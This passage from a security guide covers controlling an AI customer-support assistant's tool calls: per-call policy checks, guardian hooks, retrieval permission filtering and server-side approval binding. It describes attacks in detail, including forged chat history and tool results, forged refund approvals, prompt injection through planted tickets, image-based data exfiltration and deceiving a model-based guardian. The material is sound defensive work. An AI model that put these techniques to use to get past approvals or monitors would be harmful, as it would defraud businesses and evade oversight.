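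Narrow tools offer less protection for coding agents, because a single tool that runs commands can do almost anything. Such agents need a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files, limited network access and no credentials for live systems. The support assistant runs no code written by the model, so it needs only a limit on which services its server can connect to: the database, the index, the model host, the payment provider and the mail service. No sandbox would prevent AC-02, because the assistant must reach the payment provider to do its job.

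### A policy on every call

Help Net Security quotes Rittenhouse and Johnson as writing that "the model is never the control." Their most important recommendation is to deny tool calls by default. A policy engine, a program that applies written rules, checks each call when the agent makes it and lets it run only if a rule allows it. They name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as engines that can do this at scale.

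For the support assistant, the rules could look like this:

| Tool | The server supplies | The call runs only if |
|---|---|---|
| `search_docs` | The customer's identity | The search covers only material that the customer may read |
| `get_customer` | The customer number | The session is valid |
| `issue_refund` | The customer number and the payment method | The charge belongs to the customer, is less than 30 days old and has enough left to refund, and the 30-day total stays within $100 or staff have approved |
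| `send_email` | The recipient | The message concerns the customer's open case, and the customer has received fewer than five emails today |

If a developer adds a fifth tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the tool does not work. This is inconvenient but safe, whereas a list of forbidden actions would let the new tool do anything not on the list. The server should also refuse a call when the policy engine fails to answer.

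The refund rule needs information that is not in the call. Rittenhouse and Johnson want the engine to evaluate each call separately, by what it touches and what happens if it goes wrong. Five refunds of $90 look harmless when evaluated this way. The server must add the customer's recent refund total to what it sends the engine, or the engine will overlook the combined amount, as the original limit did.

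The guidance also sends high-impact actions to a person whatever the confidence score, and lets low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended. This is harder to accept for refunds. If the score comes from the model, the model regains some control over small actions, and AC-02 consists entirely of small actions. A deceived model may also produce a high score. The support team can leave out the score and rely on refund amounts.

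The guidance also recommends safeguards in case prevention fails. Backups should be out of reach of the agent's credentials, a sensible precaution after what happened to Lemkin's database. Circuit breakers should suspend an agent once it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. For instance, the support business could stop all automatic refunds when the day's total reaches five times the usual amount. This limit works from the first day, while detection of unusual behaviour takes longer to set up because the guidance calls for at least 30 days of data before anyone tunes the detection rules.

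### The Agent Control Standard

A policy engine needs a place in the agent's workflow where it can stop a call. Every agent framework arranges this differently, and the Agent Control Standard (ACS) aims to provide a common way to do it. Version 0.1.0 came out on 27 May 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use it. The security company Zenity originally developed ACS, and it came under OWASP in September 2026, according to the news site Forkast. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* now lists it as part of the foundation's generative AI security project.

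Business Wire's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, a press release, describes three layers. Instrument defines the points at which outside software can intervene, Trace defines a common format for logs, and Inspect defines an inventory of the agent's models and tools that stays up to date while it runs. Enforcement happens in the first layer, through hooks. A hook is a point where the agent's host pauses and asks another program for a decision. For a refund it would work as follows:

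1. The model returns a call to `issue_refund`.
2. The application server extracts the arguments but does not run the tool.
3. The server sends the tool's name, the arguments and some context to a separate program, which the standard calls a Guardian Agent.
4. The guardian applies its policies and returns a verdict, which may be to allow, deny or modify the call.
5. The server runs the tool, refuses to run it, or runs it with the changed arguments.

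*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) adds two more verdicts, to ask about the action or to defer it. OWASP's *Supported hooks*, documentation for the closely related Agent Observability Standard, includes another hook after the tool has finished, so that the guardian can block or change the result before the agent processes it. Other hooks cover messages, memory and retrieved documents. AWS recommends similar checkpoints to its customers because Bedrock Guardrails protect the model's boundary but not the data that agents exchange with tools.

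The documentation's examples show how much a guardian depends on the context it receives. In OWASP's sample request for a tool call, an agent that manages a mailbox tries to send a text message about a security alert. The request contains the tool's arguments, details of the agent, a session number, the time and the model's reasoning, but it does not identify a user, as the samples for chat messages do. A guardian with only this information could not detect AC-03 unless it looked up who owned the session. It should also give the model's reasoning little weight, since a deceived model's reasoning would be mistaken.

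OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, marked as a work in progress, gives an example of a modified call. An agent requests every field of every customer, and the guardian changes the query to return only the numbers and names of at most 100 customers. This limits bulk disclosure, but in a customer chat it could still reveal 100 strangers' names. The right modification for AC-03 would restrict the query to the customer in the session.

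A shared standard could save a business from rewriting its policies for every framework. It is still new, and the fullest descriptions come from companies that sell related products, including Pillar Security, a founding contributor that published Fogel's article. In an undated copy of the Agent Control Standard repository, the roadmap puts a working agent that supports deny and modify in its last stage. A team should therefore check that its framework enforces a "deny" rather than just logging it. It also needs to find any tool that runs without passing through the hook, such as one on the model provider's own machines. If the guardian is a language model, an attacker may be able to deceive both it and the agent.

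Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* has the same initials but is a separate project, part of Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents. Its main component is a file that defines where, when and how policies apply. Microsoft intends this file to work with any agent framework or policy engine.

### Asking a person

A member of staff makes the last check before a large refund and can notice things that no rule covers. However, staff who see the same harmless request all day stop reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue.

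An example with invented figures shows why it is hard to stop reviewers from approving requests without reading them. Suppose staff at the support business must review every refund, 300 a day, and one in 500 is fraudulent. At two minutes each, the reviews take ten hours a day. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time and lets through a fraudulent refund about every other day, probably without ever finding out. If only totals above $100 need approval, there might be 30 requests a day, which staff could read properly in an hour. Requiring fewer approvals may therefore catch more fraud, provided that code limits the refunds nobody reviews.

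Because the assistant may repeat a customer's false story, the approval page should show the reviewer the date of the charge, the amount and any earlier refunds from the database, alongside the customer's own words. The server must also verify that the approval is genuine and prevent anyone from using it for another refund (see AC-05 and AC-08).

The 30-day total is the most important item on the page in AC-02. Without it, the server would pay the first $90 automatically, and four staff members could each receive one of the other requests, see nothing wrong and approve it.

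## Over-broad retrieval

Over-broad retrieval means adding material to the model's input that the user isn't allowed to see or that the task doesn't need. Any text in the input can end up in a reply, an email or a log, so the support team has to restrict what the model reads as well as limit the assistant's refunds and emails.

Suppose a customer asks for a $40 refund and the search returns another customer's ticket. This is unauthorised retrieval, because she has no right to read it. If the search instead returns her own ticket from two years ago, in which she asked to pause her subscription during cancer treatment, the retrieval is unnecessary. She is allowed to read that ticket, but nobody needs it to process the refund.

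### Why permitted material still matters

A permission check establishes that the customer may read her old ticket, but it doesn't control what happens to the text afterwards. The assistant might mention the treatment in a confirmation sent to an address she shares with her family, or a developer might read the conversation while investigating a fault.

Attackers can also exploit whatever an assistant can fetch. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes through crafted web addresses. As with EchoLeak, the victim's own assistant was allowed to retrieve the stolen data. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, warns that zero unauthorised retrieval does not show what happens when the user is authorised.

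A milder case came to light early in 2026. Companies had set policies telling Microsoft 365 Copilot to skip emails labelled confidential, but a coding error let it summarise those in the user's own Drafts and Sent Items. Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That may well be true, but the policies separately restricted what Copilot should process, and the error bypassed that restriction.

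*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model can also infer private facts from fragments that reveal little separately, so checking the user's identity before the search is not enough. For example, one ticket might mention a hospital, another a change of address and a third a request to pause payments.

Unnecessary retrieval is harder to control than unauthorised retrieval because no system lists what each task needs. Microsoft recommends "just enough access", which limits each user to the information their job requires. But a job covers many tasks, so the team has to set narrower limits itself. It could exclude closed tickets from the search unless the customer refers to one, and have `get_customer` return only the charges when the question is about a charge, though each restriction will occasionally make an answer worse.

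### Retrieved text and memorised text

A model can also reproduce text from its training data. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) says its access controls do not protect against this, because they determine what enters the model's input and cannot change what the model learned earlier.

The remedies differ too. Deleting a ticket from the business's index and caches prevents later searches from finding it, but would not change a model already trained on that ticket. The support business trains no model, so its problem is retrieval. It would have both problems if it later trained a model on old tickets.

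### How a search by meaning works

Many document searches rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For `search_docs`, whose index already holds the articles and tickets as passages, the process has three steps:

1. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.
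2. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector.
3. The index returns the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's, perhaps the best ten.

Comparing the question with every passage in a very large index takes too long, so most systems use an approximate search. A common method, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the question. It is fast but can miss some of the closest passages. Recall is the share of the closest passages that the search returns.

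None of these steps uses the customer's identity. Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance-authorization gap. For a question *q* from user *u*, they say a secure search of a collection *D* should return

{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }.

Here θ is the minimum relevance a document needs to be returned, and *P* is the policy that permits or denies access to document *d*. An ordinary search checks relevance but not permission.

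The index also needs protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that someone who has a vector can recover most of the text it encodes. Anyone who can read the stored vectors can therefore read much of the collection. Early releases of several vector databases nevertheless had no authentication.

### Where permissions get lost

The ticket system records who may read each ticket. The index is a copy of the tickets and has to keep those permissions, which can be lost in several places.

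**Indexing.** If the server copies permissions along with the text, the copy goes out of date when somebody changes the original. Microsoft documents this problem in the program that copies SharePoint files into Azure AI Search. Earlier preview versions captured a file's permissions only once. The May 2026 preview picks up changes to files that have their own permissions, but when a folder's or site's permissions change, the index keeps the old ones for files that inherit them until an administrator requests a refresh. Similarly, if the support business's staff attach a ticket to the wrong account and then move it, the index may keep showing it to the wrong customer.

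When a ticket is split into passages, its permissions do not automatically apply to them. Microsoft tells developers to copy the permission fields onto every passage. Summaries are harder to restrict, because a weekly digest of billing complaints may draw on 200 customers' tickets. The safe rule is to show the digest only to people who may read all of those tickets, which excludes every customer.

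**Caches and conversation memory.** The server might store the results for "charged twice refund policy" and reuse them when another customer asks the same thing. If the stored entry does not record whose search it was, the second customer gets passages chosen for the first. Saved conversations cause a similar problem when a user loses access to text that is already in the history. Arceo and Narsing recommend storing such data separately for each tenant (a customer or organisation that shares the system) and checking authorisation again at every turn.

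A search service can apply permissions only if the request identifies the user. Two 2025 preview versions of Azure AI Search returned every document when an application sent its own service key without a user's token, according to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*. In November 2025, Microsoft changed this so that requests without a user token no longer return protected documents.

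A team may fetch everything and tell the model to reveal only what the user is allowed to see, instead of enforcing permissions with a check. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested a similar approach, in which models wrote database queries under rules about which rows each role could read. Across 298 combinations of question and role, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 2.82% of cases and DeepSeek-Coder in 50.34%. Newer models may do better, but at 1,000 searches a day, even a 2.82% rate would mean about 28 violations daily. Adding a second model as a filter does not solve the problem either. *ARBITER* (2025) built one that enforced role permissions with 85% accuracy on synthetic data, and acknowledges that it is not ready to deploy.

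To prevent this last mistake, SANS and AWS guidance reported by Help Net Security recommends that the application limit the query to the user's permissions at retrieval time, using the company's existing access system, and filter the results before they reach the model's input.

### AC-04: somebody else's ticket

Suppose the support index holds 100,000 passages, of which 4,990 come from help articles and the rest from customers' tickets. A customer whose own tickets contain ten passages is allowed to read those and the help articles, which together make up 5,000 passages, or 5% of the index.

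This customer has just moved house and asks why the business charged them twice. In March, another customer wrote a ticket about a double charge after a move and gave both their old and new addresses. The ticket resembles the question more closely than any article does, so `search_docs` ranks it first. The application server adds the ticket to the input, and the model replies that the same thing happened to another customer, names the street that customer moved to, and explains how staff resolved the problem.

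The person asking did nothing wrong and needed only an ordinary session. A dishonest customer could do the same on purpose by asking about divorces, illnesses or unpaid bills. The harm is done once a stranger's details appear in the chat. If the model uses the ticket without showing it, nobody has read it yet, but the business has still needlessly sent it to the model host.

As a control, the server adds a condition to every search that limits the results to passages from published help articles and passages whose customer number matches the session. The model supplies the search words but has no argument for changing the condition. The condition also keeps a stranger's planted ticket (AC-01) out of the chat.

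Matching on customer number alone could still show customers the private notes that staff write about them on tickets, because those notes carry the same number. Each passage therefore also needs a type field, and the condition should admit only the types that customers may read. It should exclude any passage missing its customer number or type.

### Filtering after the search

The server could apply this condition after the search by taking the ten best passages and discarding those the customer may not read. As long as it does so before it builds the model's input, no stranger's ticket gets through. But few results remain. If permission is unrelated to relevance, each passage has a 5% chance of being allowed, so the expected number left is

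10 × 0.05 = 0.5,

and the chance that none is left is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

About 60% of searches would return nothing, even though the index contains 5,000 passages that the customer is allowed to read. In practice, permission and relevance are related. Articles are written to answer common questions, which makes them more likely to be retrieved, but customers describe their problems in similar words, so other customers' tickets may outrank the articles.

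The team would probably notice the empty results long before it noticed a leak. When customers complain that the assistant knows nothing, the quickest fix is to loosen the filter, for instance by letting through tickets from anyone on the same plan. Answers improve right away, but the assistant now leaks other customers' tickets. The leaks produce no error message, and the customers whose tickets leak can't report it because they don't see the chat.

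A safer fix is to fetch more candidates. With 200, an average of ten would remain after filtering, though about 45% of searches would still return fewer than ten. *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) explains that the right number is hard to choose because too few candidates leave too few results and too many slow the search. Milvus, a vector database, therefore starts with the number of results wanted and doubles it until enough pass the filter. In this example, it would usually need six searches, the last for 320 passages.

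Arceo and Narsing measured how much recall can suffer when passages are filtered after retrieval. They fetched five times as many passages as they needed and kept the best five that passed the filter. No unauthorised passage got through at any index size, but recall fell from perfect with 100 passages in the index to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Recall was inversely proportional to the size of the index, as one would expect if the number of permitted passages stayed the same while the number of unauthorised ones grew.

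### Filtering before the search

Filtering first means finding the permitted passages and ranking only those.

| Method | Work for one question | Permitted passages returned |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the ten best afterwards | One ordinary search | 0.5 on average, none in about 60% of searches |
| Fetch 200 and filter afterwards | One larger search | 10 on average, fewer than ten in about 45% of searches |
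| Filter first and compare every permitted passage | 5,000 comparisons | The ten best, every time |

For the support assistant, 5,000 comparisons is a modest workload. Elastic, which makes search software, suggests comparing every vector when fewer than 10,000 documents pass the filter.

In a larger collection, a search on behalf of a member of staff who may read 30% of ten million passages would take three million comparisons, so the system has to combine the filter with an approximate search. The links that HNSW follows may then lead mostly through forbidden passages. According to *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025), the remaining links may no longer connect if the search skips those passages. *RACORN* (2026) tested several methods with very selective filters, and two of the graph methods had a recall below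 0.03 when 0.1% of the items passed. HNSW kept its recall, but its search time grew in inverse proportion to the share that passed. At 0.1%, comparing all permitted items was fastest, provided the system already had a list of them.

A filter inside the database may run after the search rather than before it. Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension, as one of the systems that can filter during the search and keep recall high. However, *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) describes pgvector's HNSW search as filtering afterwards, with lower recall expected when few items pass the filter. The database withholds forbidden rows either way, but a team that relies on the recommendation could still get the empty results it was trying to avoid. It should therefore measure recall with its own permissions in place.

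Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* recommends filtering before the search in all scenarios and warns that the service's strictest option for filtering afterwards can return no results. The permission check adds little delay. In Arceo and Narsing's system, it took about 19 milliseconds, mostly to confirm the user's identity, while the hosted model took three to seven seconds to answer.

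The support team can avoid most of the difficulty by splitting the index. AWS re:Post's *How metadata filter selectivity affects recall in Amazon S3 Vectors* advises developers to turn coarse filter fields into separate indexes. Every customer may read every published article, so an index of articles needs no per-customer filter. The customer's own tickets, which amount to ten passages, can stay out of that index so that the article search cannot leak them. An ordinary database query can fetch them by customer number.

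### What happens in shared systems

Arceo and Narsing also tested leakage between tenants. They created three artificial departments (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each, and made 300 requests in which a user from one department asked for another's documents. Without a permission filter, 98–100% of the requests returned something the user should not have seen. With the filter, none did. A further 90 requests contained prompt injections, and the filter stopped all of them because it does not read the prompt.

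The high leakage rate is unsurprising, since a search with no permission filter should return the documents a user asks for, but it shows that the ranking provides almost no accidental protection. The zero rate depends on assumptions that Arceo and Narsing state, including that every document has a correct ownership label and that the database applies its filters correctly.

Most real systems have a filter, so a more realistic danger is a filter that occasionally fails. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, simulated this with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. They compared a filter in the application's code, with bugs typical of such code, against a filter inside the database. The application's filter leaked in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%), and the database's filter leaked in none. The 0.2% reflects the bugs they chose to simulate, so it doesn't estimate how often real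 systems leak. The result still illustrates why a database filter is a useful second barrier here, as it is for AC-03.

Two incidents suggest how such gaps arise. In 2025, a bug in an MCP server from the project management company Asana may have exposed customers' data to other users for about a month, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. In August 2026, a security researcher reported that users of tl;dv, an AI notetaking service, could read more than 180,000 meeting records from other organisations. By Timewell's account, only one of the database's ten containers lacked the correct protection. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* warns that checking permissions on most requests is not enough, because an attacker needs only one way in.

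Even a correct filter isolates data less strongly than separate databases do. AWS's design builds a filter from policy rules for each query. AWS calls this logical isolation and says that the infrastructure does not enforce it. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) studies systems that share one index and remove forbidden rows after retrieval, and describes how an attacker who can send complex queries may reconstruct hidden rows from indirect signals. The support assistant does not let customers send such queries, but a business that stores medical or legal records for competing clients might reasonably pay for separate indexes.

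### The objection that the permissions were already wrong

Workplace assistants seem different because they search on behalf of an employee who already has access. Microsoft states that Copilot shows users only organisational data that they have permission to view. If it reveals a list of planned redundancies, the employee could already have opened that file. On this view, the company should correct its permissions rather than blame the assistant.

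The objection is right about the cause. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes how employees get far more access than anyone intended, through sites open to the whole company, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Removing the assistant would leave all of these in place.

But the risk depends on how likely somebody is to find the file, as well as on whether they are allowed to open it. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that companies had relied on friction to deter curious employees, and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, so he has an interest here, but the argument does not depend on his word. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees who each ask an assistant ten questions a day, and one question in a million brings up the redundancy list. On average, somebody will see the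 list every 50 working days without looking for it. Before the assistant, an employee would have had to suspect that the file existed and spend hours searching for it.

Microsoft explains that one of its controls, Restricted Content Discovery, keeps a site's content out of Copilot and company-wide search without changing the site's permissions. That is useful only if ease of search matters as well as permissions. The control is best as a temporary measure because anyone with the link can still open the files, and Microsoft accordingly lists interim protections for Copilot before correcting access.

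Companies seem to take the risk seriously. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two-thirds of organisations in a survey by the vendor CoreView had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it would expose confidential data. The survey measured worry, which CoreView may benefit from, so it is weak evidence of how often such exposure occurs. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) calls the lack of guardrails when Copilot launched "staggering".

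The objection fails for AC-04 because only the service account, not the customers, had permission to read other customers' tickets. It does apply to an assistant for the support staff. The business's rules let staff read a customer's tickets while handling that customer's case, but the existing search always covers every customer's tickets. Staff who search by hand may rarely notice the difference. An assistant would bring other customers' tickets into every case, so the business should limit the assistant's search to the articles and the open case. A wider search should be a separate action that the server logs.

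## Frontend authority

The search filter uses a customer number to exclude other customers' tickets. If that number comes from the browser, anyone who edits the request can read another customer's tickets, because the filter uses whatever number the request contains.

Frontend authority means letting the browser or app decide something that only the server can safely decide, such as a role, a price or an approval. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this old weakness client-side enforcement of server-side security. The server relies on the client (the user's browser or app) to carry out a check meant to protect the server. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 285 known vulnerabilities of this kind. One was in a website plugin that let the browser report which prize a visitor had won, so visitors could always pick the most valuable one.

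A team can look for the weakness by asking whether a user could break any business rule by rewriting what the browser sends. This is easy to do because browsers include developer tools that let users copy, edit and resend requests. Suppose the support page hides the refund button for charges older than 30 days. Unless the server also checks the date, a user can get around the 30-day rule by editing a request.

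A customer can break some rules without rewriting anything. The Dishonest Customer who falsely claimed a promise had been made by phone used the ordinary page, and the server paid because nobody had written a date check. With frontend authority, the check exists but runs on a machine the customer controls.

Broken authentication is a different fault, in which the server misidentifies the user. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw that only a correctly authenticated user could exploit. (CVE numbers identify individual vulnerabilities.) It affected Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. If the last message in a request contained a tool call, the service could run the tool without invoking the model, bypassing the security controls attached to the model. The service therefore let a user issue a call that should have come from the model. AWS now rejects such messages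 on the server.

An interface that only misleads is a separate case. If the page shows "refund approved" while the server is still waiting for staff to approve it, the customer will be annoyed later, but no money has moved.

### What AI features put in the client's hands

Web shops learned long ago not to accept a price from the browser. AI features add to the data that a server shouldn't trust from the browser, mostly because of how they handle conversation history. A model retains nothing between requests, so a program has to resend the conversation each time. *Overview*, part of Pydantic's documentation for its agent framework, explains that two common protocols, AG-UI and Vercel's AI data stream, have the client send the full history with every request. This lets any server answer any message without looking up earlier ones, but it also lets the user rewrite the assistant's side of the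 conversation.

A customer of the support business could insert a fake assistant turn agreeing that staff have allowed an exception, or a fake `get_customer` result showing a second $40 charge that never happened. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns that a forged tool result can steer the model's next step. OpenAI's published order of precedence for its gpt-oss models ranks tool results last, but that order settles conflicts between instructions, and a forged charge is a claim of fact. Even a model that follows the order closely would probably act on the forged charge, because it has no other source for the customer's charges.

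The history can also contain file addresses. By default, Pydantic drops those that point to private cloud storage, because the server would fetch them with its own service account and become a confused deputy.

Depending on the design, the client may control several other things:

- The system prompt. Microsoft, in its security guidance for AG-UI, warns that a malicious client can add system messages of its own. Pydantic's software removes these by default and uses the developer's prompt.
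- The list of tools. AG-UI clients can define tools, and the model reads their descriptions. Microsoft's example is a tool whose description tells the model to call it with every available user ID.
- The customer or tenant number. Taking it from the model is no safer than taking it from the browser. AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) concerns memory tools that kept tenants apart by a single field, which the model could set.
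- The model's confidence score. If the page receives a score of 0.6 with a reply and sends it back with the next request, a customer can return 0.99. AG-UI has a field for forwarding arbitrary data to later systems, and Microsoft advises treating it as untrusted.
- The "approved" flag, which is the subject of AC-05.

### AC-05: an approval from the browser

Customer 20417 bought a $400 annual plan 12 days ago and wants a full refund, which needs approval. In the first version of the assistant, staff and customers use the same chat page. When a staff member presses "Approve", the page adds an `approved` field to its next request. The customer finds this field in the page's code, which every visitor downloads, and sends the following request.

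| Part of the request | As sent | What the server should do |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | Genuine | Check it and take the customer's identity from it |
| `customer_number` | 20417 | Ignore it and use the number from the session |
| `role` | "support_staff" | Ignore it and look up the role in the account record |
| `history` | The real conversation, plus an invented assistant turn saying that staff have approved the refund | Discard it and load the stored conversation |
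| `charge` | The annual plan | Treat it as the customer's choice, then check who paid the charge and when |
| `amount` | $400 | Work out the refundable amount from the payment records |
| `approved` | true | Ignore it and look for an approval given in a staff session |
| `message` | "Please complete my refund" | Pass it to the model as the customer's words |

The server discards most of the request, leaving only a signed-in customer's request for a refund of their own charge, which any customer may make. It finds no approval, so it records a pending refund of $400 and puts it in the staff queue.

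The page can still hide buttons and reject mistyped amounts. MITRE notes that client-side checks give users quick feedback and can help detect attacks, because input that the page would have rejected must have bypassed those checks to reach the server. For instance, once the team removes `approved` from the page, the server should log any request that still contains it, because the request comes from an outdated tab or from someone tampering.

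### Rebuilding the request on the server

Microsoft recommends placing a trusted server between the browser and the agent. This server accepts little more than the text of a message, labels that text as coming from the user, and builds everything else itself. The support business's application server can serve as this trusted server if the page sends only the new message and a conversation number, and the server loads the history from its own database.

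The conversation number then needs the same care as the customer number in AC-03. Microsoft tells developers to generate conversation numbers on the server from secure random values and to check that the conversation belongs to the person asking before processing a request. Without that check, a customer could open someone else's conversation history, even though they can no longer forge one.

Some software instead accepts the browser's history and removes the dangerous parts. NVD's *CVE-2026-65975 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records how this failed in Pydantic AI. The framework stripped unfinished tool calls from the end of the client's history, so that the agent would not run a call the model had never made. However, it worked out where the end was before it had finished cleaning. An attack could go like this:

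1. The attacker sends a history whose second-to-last message contains a forged tool call. The last is a system message.
2. The framework deletes the system message, as it should.
3. The forged call is now at the end of the history, but the framework has already decided which message to inspect.
4. The agent runs the call with the attacker's arguments.

Pydantic fixed this in versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0. Strands Agents provides a loop that strips the history until the last message contains no tool call, but warns that injected text and forged results elsewhere in the history would still reach the model. It prefers that the application build the history itself, so developers don't have to guess what an attacker might put there.

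The Pydantic flaw did not let forged calls run tools that required approval. It was most serious for applications that checked tool calls in a hook around the model's turn, because forged calls skipped that turn, much as they did in AgentCore. The support team should therefore put its refund checks in the code that carries out `issue_refund`, because every call passes through that code, including forged ones.

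### Binding an approval to its action

Ignoring the browser's flag does not help if the genuine approval is vague. Staff must approve a specific refund, including its charge and amount, and the server must carry out exactly that refund. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, written largely with banks in mind, calls this principle "What You See Is What You Sign". It describes malware that overwrites the payment details just before a bank customer authorises them, so that the customer approves one payment and the bank makes another. According to FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020), a service must also be able to verify afterwards that the user consented to the specific action. The support business would need a record of that consent if a staff member later denied approving a refund.

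Google's Agent Development Kit did not link approval to action, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026). An attacker who could insert events into the session history could forge a confirmation and run a tool without authorisation. The framework did not compare the confirmed arguments with the original tool call, check that the agent had the tool, or check that the tool needed confirmation. Google rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

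The simplest way to bind an approval to a specific action is to store the action on the server. When the model proposes a $400 refund, the server saves the customer, charge and amount under a new ID. The staff page loads those details from the server, and the staff member's browser sends back only the ID and a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the server pays the stored refund. Because the server uses its own copy of the details, editing them in the browser doesn't change the refund it pays.

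A server that keeps no record of pending actions can sign them instead. Vercel's *Tool Approvals* describes how this works in the company's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. The server computes a code from the tool's name, the call's ID and the arguments, using a secret key that never reaches the browser. The browser holds the approval request and returns it with the user's answer. If anyone has changed any of these values, the code no longer matches, and the server rejects the approval before the tool runs. The code also fails to match if the key changes between request and answer, which Vercel's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError* lists as a common cause of the error.

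Signing is optional in the AI SDK, and Vercel still labels it experimental. Without signing, the server checks the arguments against the tool's schema and reapplies its approval policy, but Vercel acknowledges that a client can still bypass human approval by forging a plausible approval response. These checks would not stop AC-05, because a $400 refund of a real charge fits the schema.

Even with signing switched on, AC-05 needs another control because the signature covers the server's approval request but not the answer. Signing is enough when the person at the browser is entitled to decide, for example about deleting their own file. In the refund chat, though, the customer could receive a genuine signed request to approve a $400 refund and answer yes, so the server must accept the answer only from a staff session. Vercel's toolkit allows this check because a denial by the server's own policy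 overrides any client approval, even one with a valid signature. Reusing a genuine approval is a separate problem (AC-08).

### When the frontend trusts the model

The opposite mistake is to let the browser act on whatever the model writes. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers software that passes a model's output to another component without adequate checks. The harm occurs when a program processes the output, whether or not anyone reads it, so this is a different problem from a person relying on a wrong answer. Because text in the model's input can control the output, OWASP compares the flaw to giving users indirect access to extra functions.

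Chat windows usually display Markdown, a simple notation for links, images and formatting. If a reply includes an image whose address contains private data, the browser can send that data to an attacker's site as soon as it loads the image, as in EchoLeak. A link leaks the same data if the customer clicks it. HTML can be worse, because it may contain a script that runs in the page and acts using the customer's logged-in session.

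Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, described the image leak as a vulnerability that appears "time and time again", and his earlier examples included ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q. GitHub fixed the leak in Copilot Chat by blocking images from untrusted domains. Mattermost, a workplace chat program, also restricted images, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-3472 Detail*, it failed to apply the restrictions properly to posts containing an AI bot's tool results. An attacker with an account could therefore still send data out when such a post was displayed on another user's screen.

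Before version 0.32.0, the note-taking program NoteGen displayed the model's replies as HTML without removing scripts, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-17496*. Instructions in a malicious reference file could make the model include an image with a script attached, and the script would run with the application's privileges when the user viewed the reply.

The first control is to treat the model, as OWASP suggests, like any other user whose text might be hostile. The support page should encode replies so that the browser displays any HTML as plain characters, and the server should do the same for `send_email`, since mail programs also render HTML. The second control is a content security policy, a list sent with the page that tells the browser where it may load images and scripts from. The browser can enforce this policy because it protects the customer, who has no reason to rewrite the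 page to get around it. The browser still cannot enforce the business's rules against its own user.

The two mistakes can also combine. In Open WebUI, a self-hosted platform for running AI models, users could edit the stored chat history to mark a document as HTML, and the server accepted the change. NVD's *CVE-2026-26192 Detail* explains that the frontend then rendered the document and ran any script inside, including when another person opened the citation in a shared chat.

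### When there is no server

An assistant that runs entirely on the user's laptop or phone has no server to make decisions, and the user can rewrite any part of it.

Often this does no harm because the only rules at stake are the user's own. For example, a user who removes a local assistant's warning about deleting files is making a decision about their own files. The user still needs protection from planted text, which a check on the device can provide if the model can't switch the check off. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) describes a tool that asked a person to approve each command before running it on the agent's host. However, the model could set the tool's `non_interactive` parameter, so a crafted prompt could bypass the approval step. A developer can adapt the earlier test to this case by asking whether the worst tool call the model could write would break any of the user's rules.

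Rules that protect other people from the user, such as a limit on a paid feature or an employer's ban on copying client files, are much harder to enforce. OWASP's advice on transactions assumes that the user's computer may not be secure, and suggests keeping signing keys in secure hardware, such as a smart card or a protected part of the processor. That makes a signature hard to forge, but a user who controls the rest of the device can still change what the program submits for signing. Filters around a local model offer less protection. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attack got past the filters on Apple's on-device model by combining prompt injection with a character that reverses the direction of text. Apple fixed this in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, but the fix protects only devices that install the update.

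The component that authorises an action must be outside the user's control, but it does not have to be on a remote server. On a child's tablet, the operating system can enforce the parents' rules as long as the child does not know their password. If the user owns the device and controls everything on it, the business has to move the decision to a server or accept the risk. The choice is easy for refunds because the application server would pay the refund even if the support assistant's model ran on the customer's phone. The server could treat every tool call from the phone as a request from that customer.

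## Schema drift

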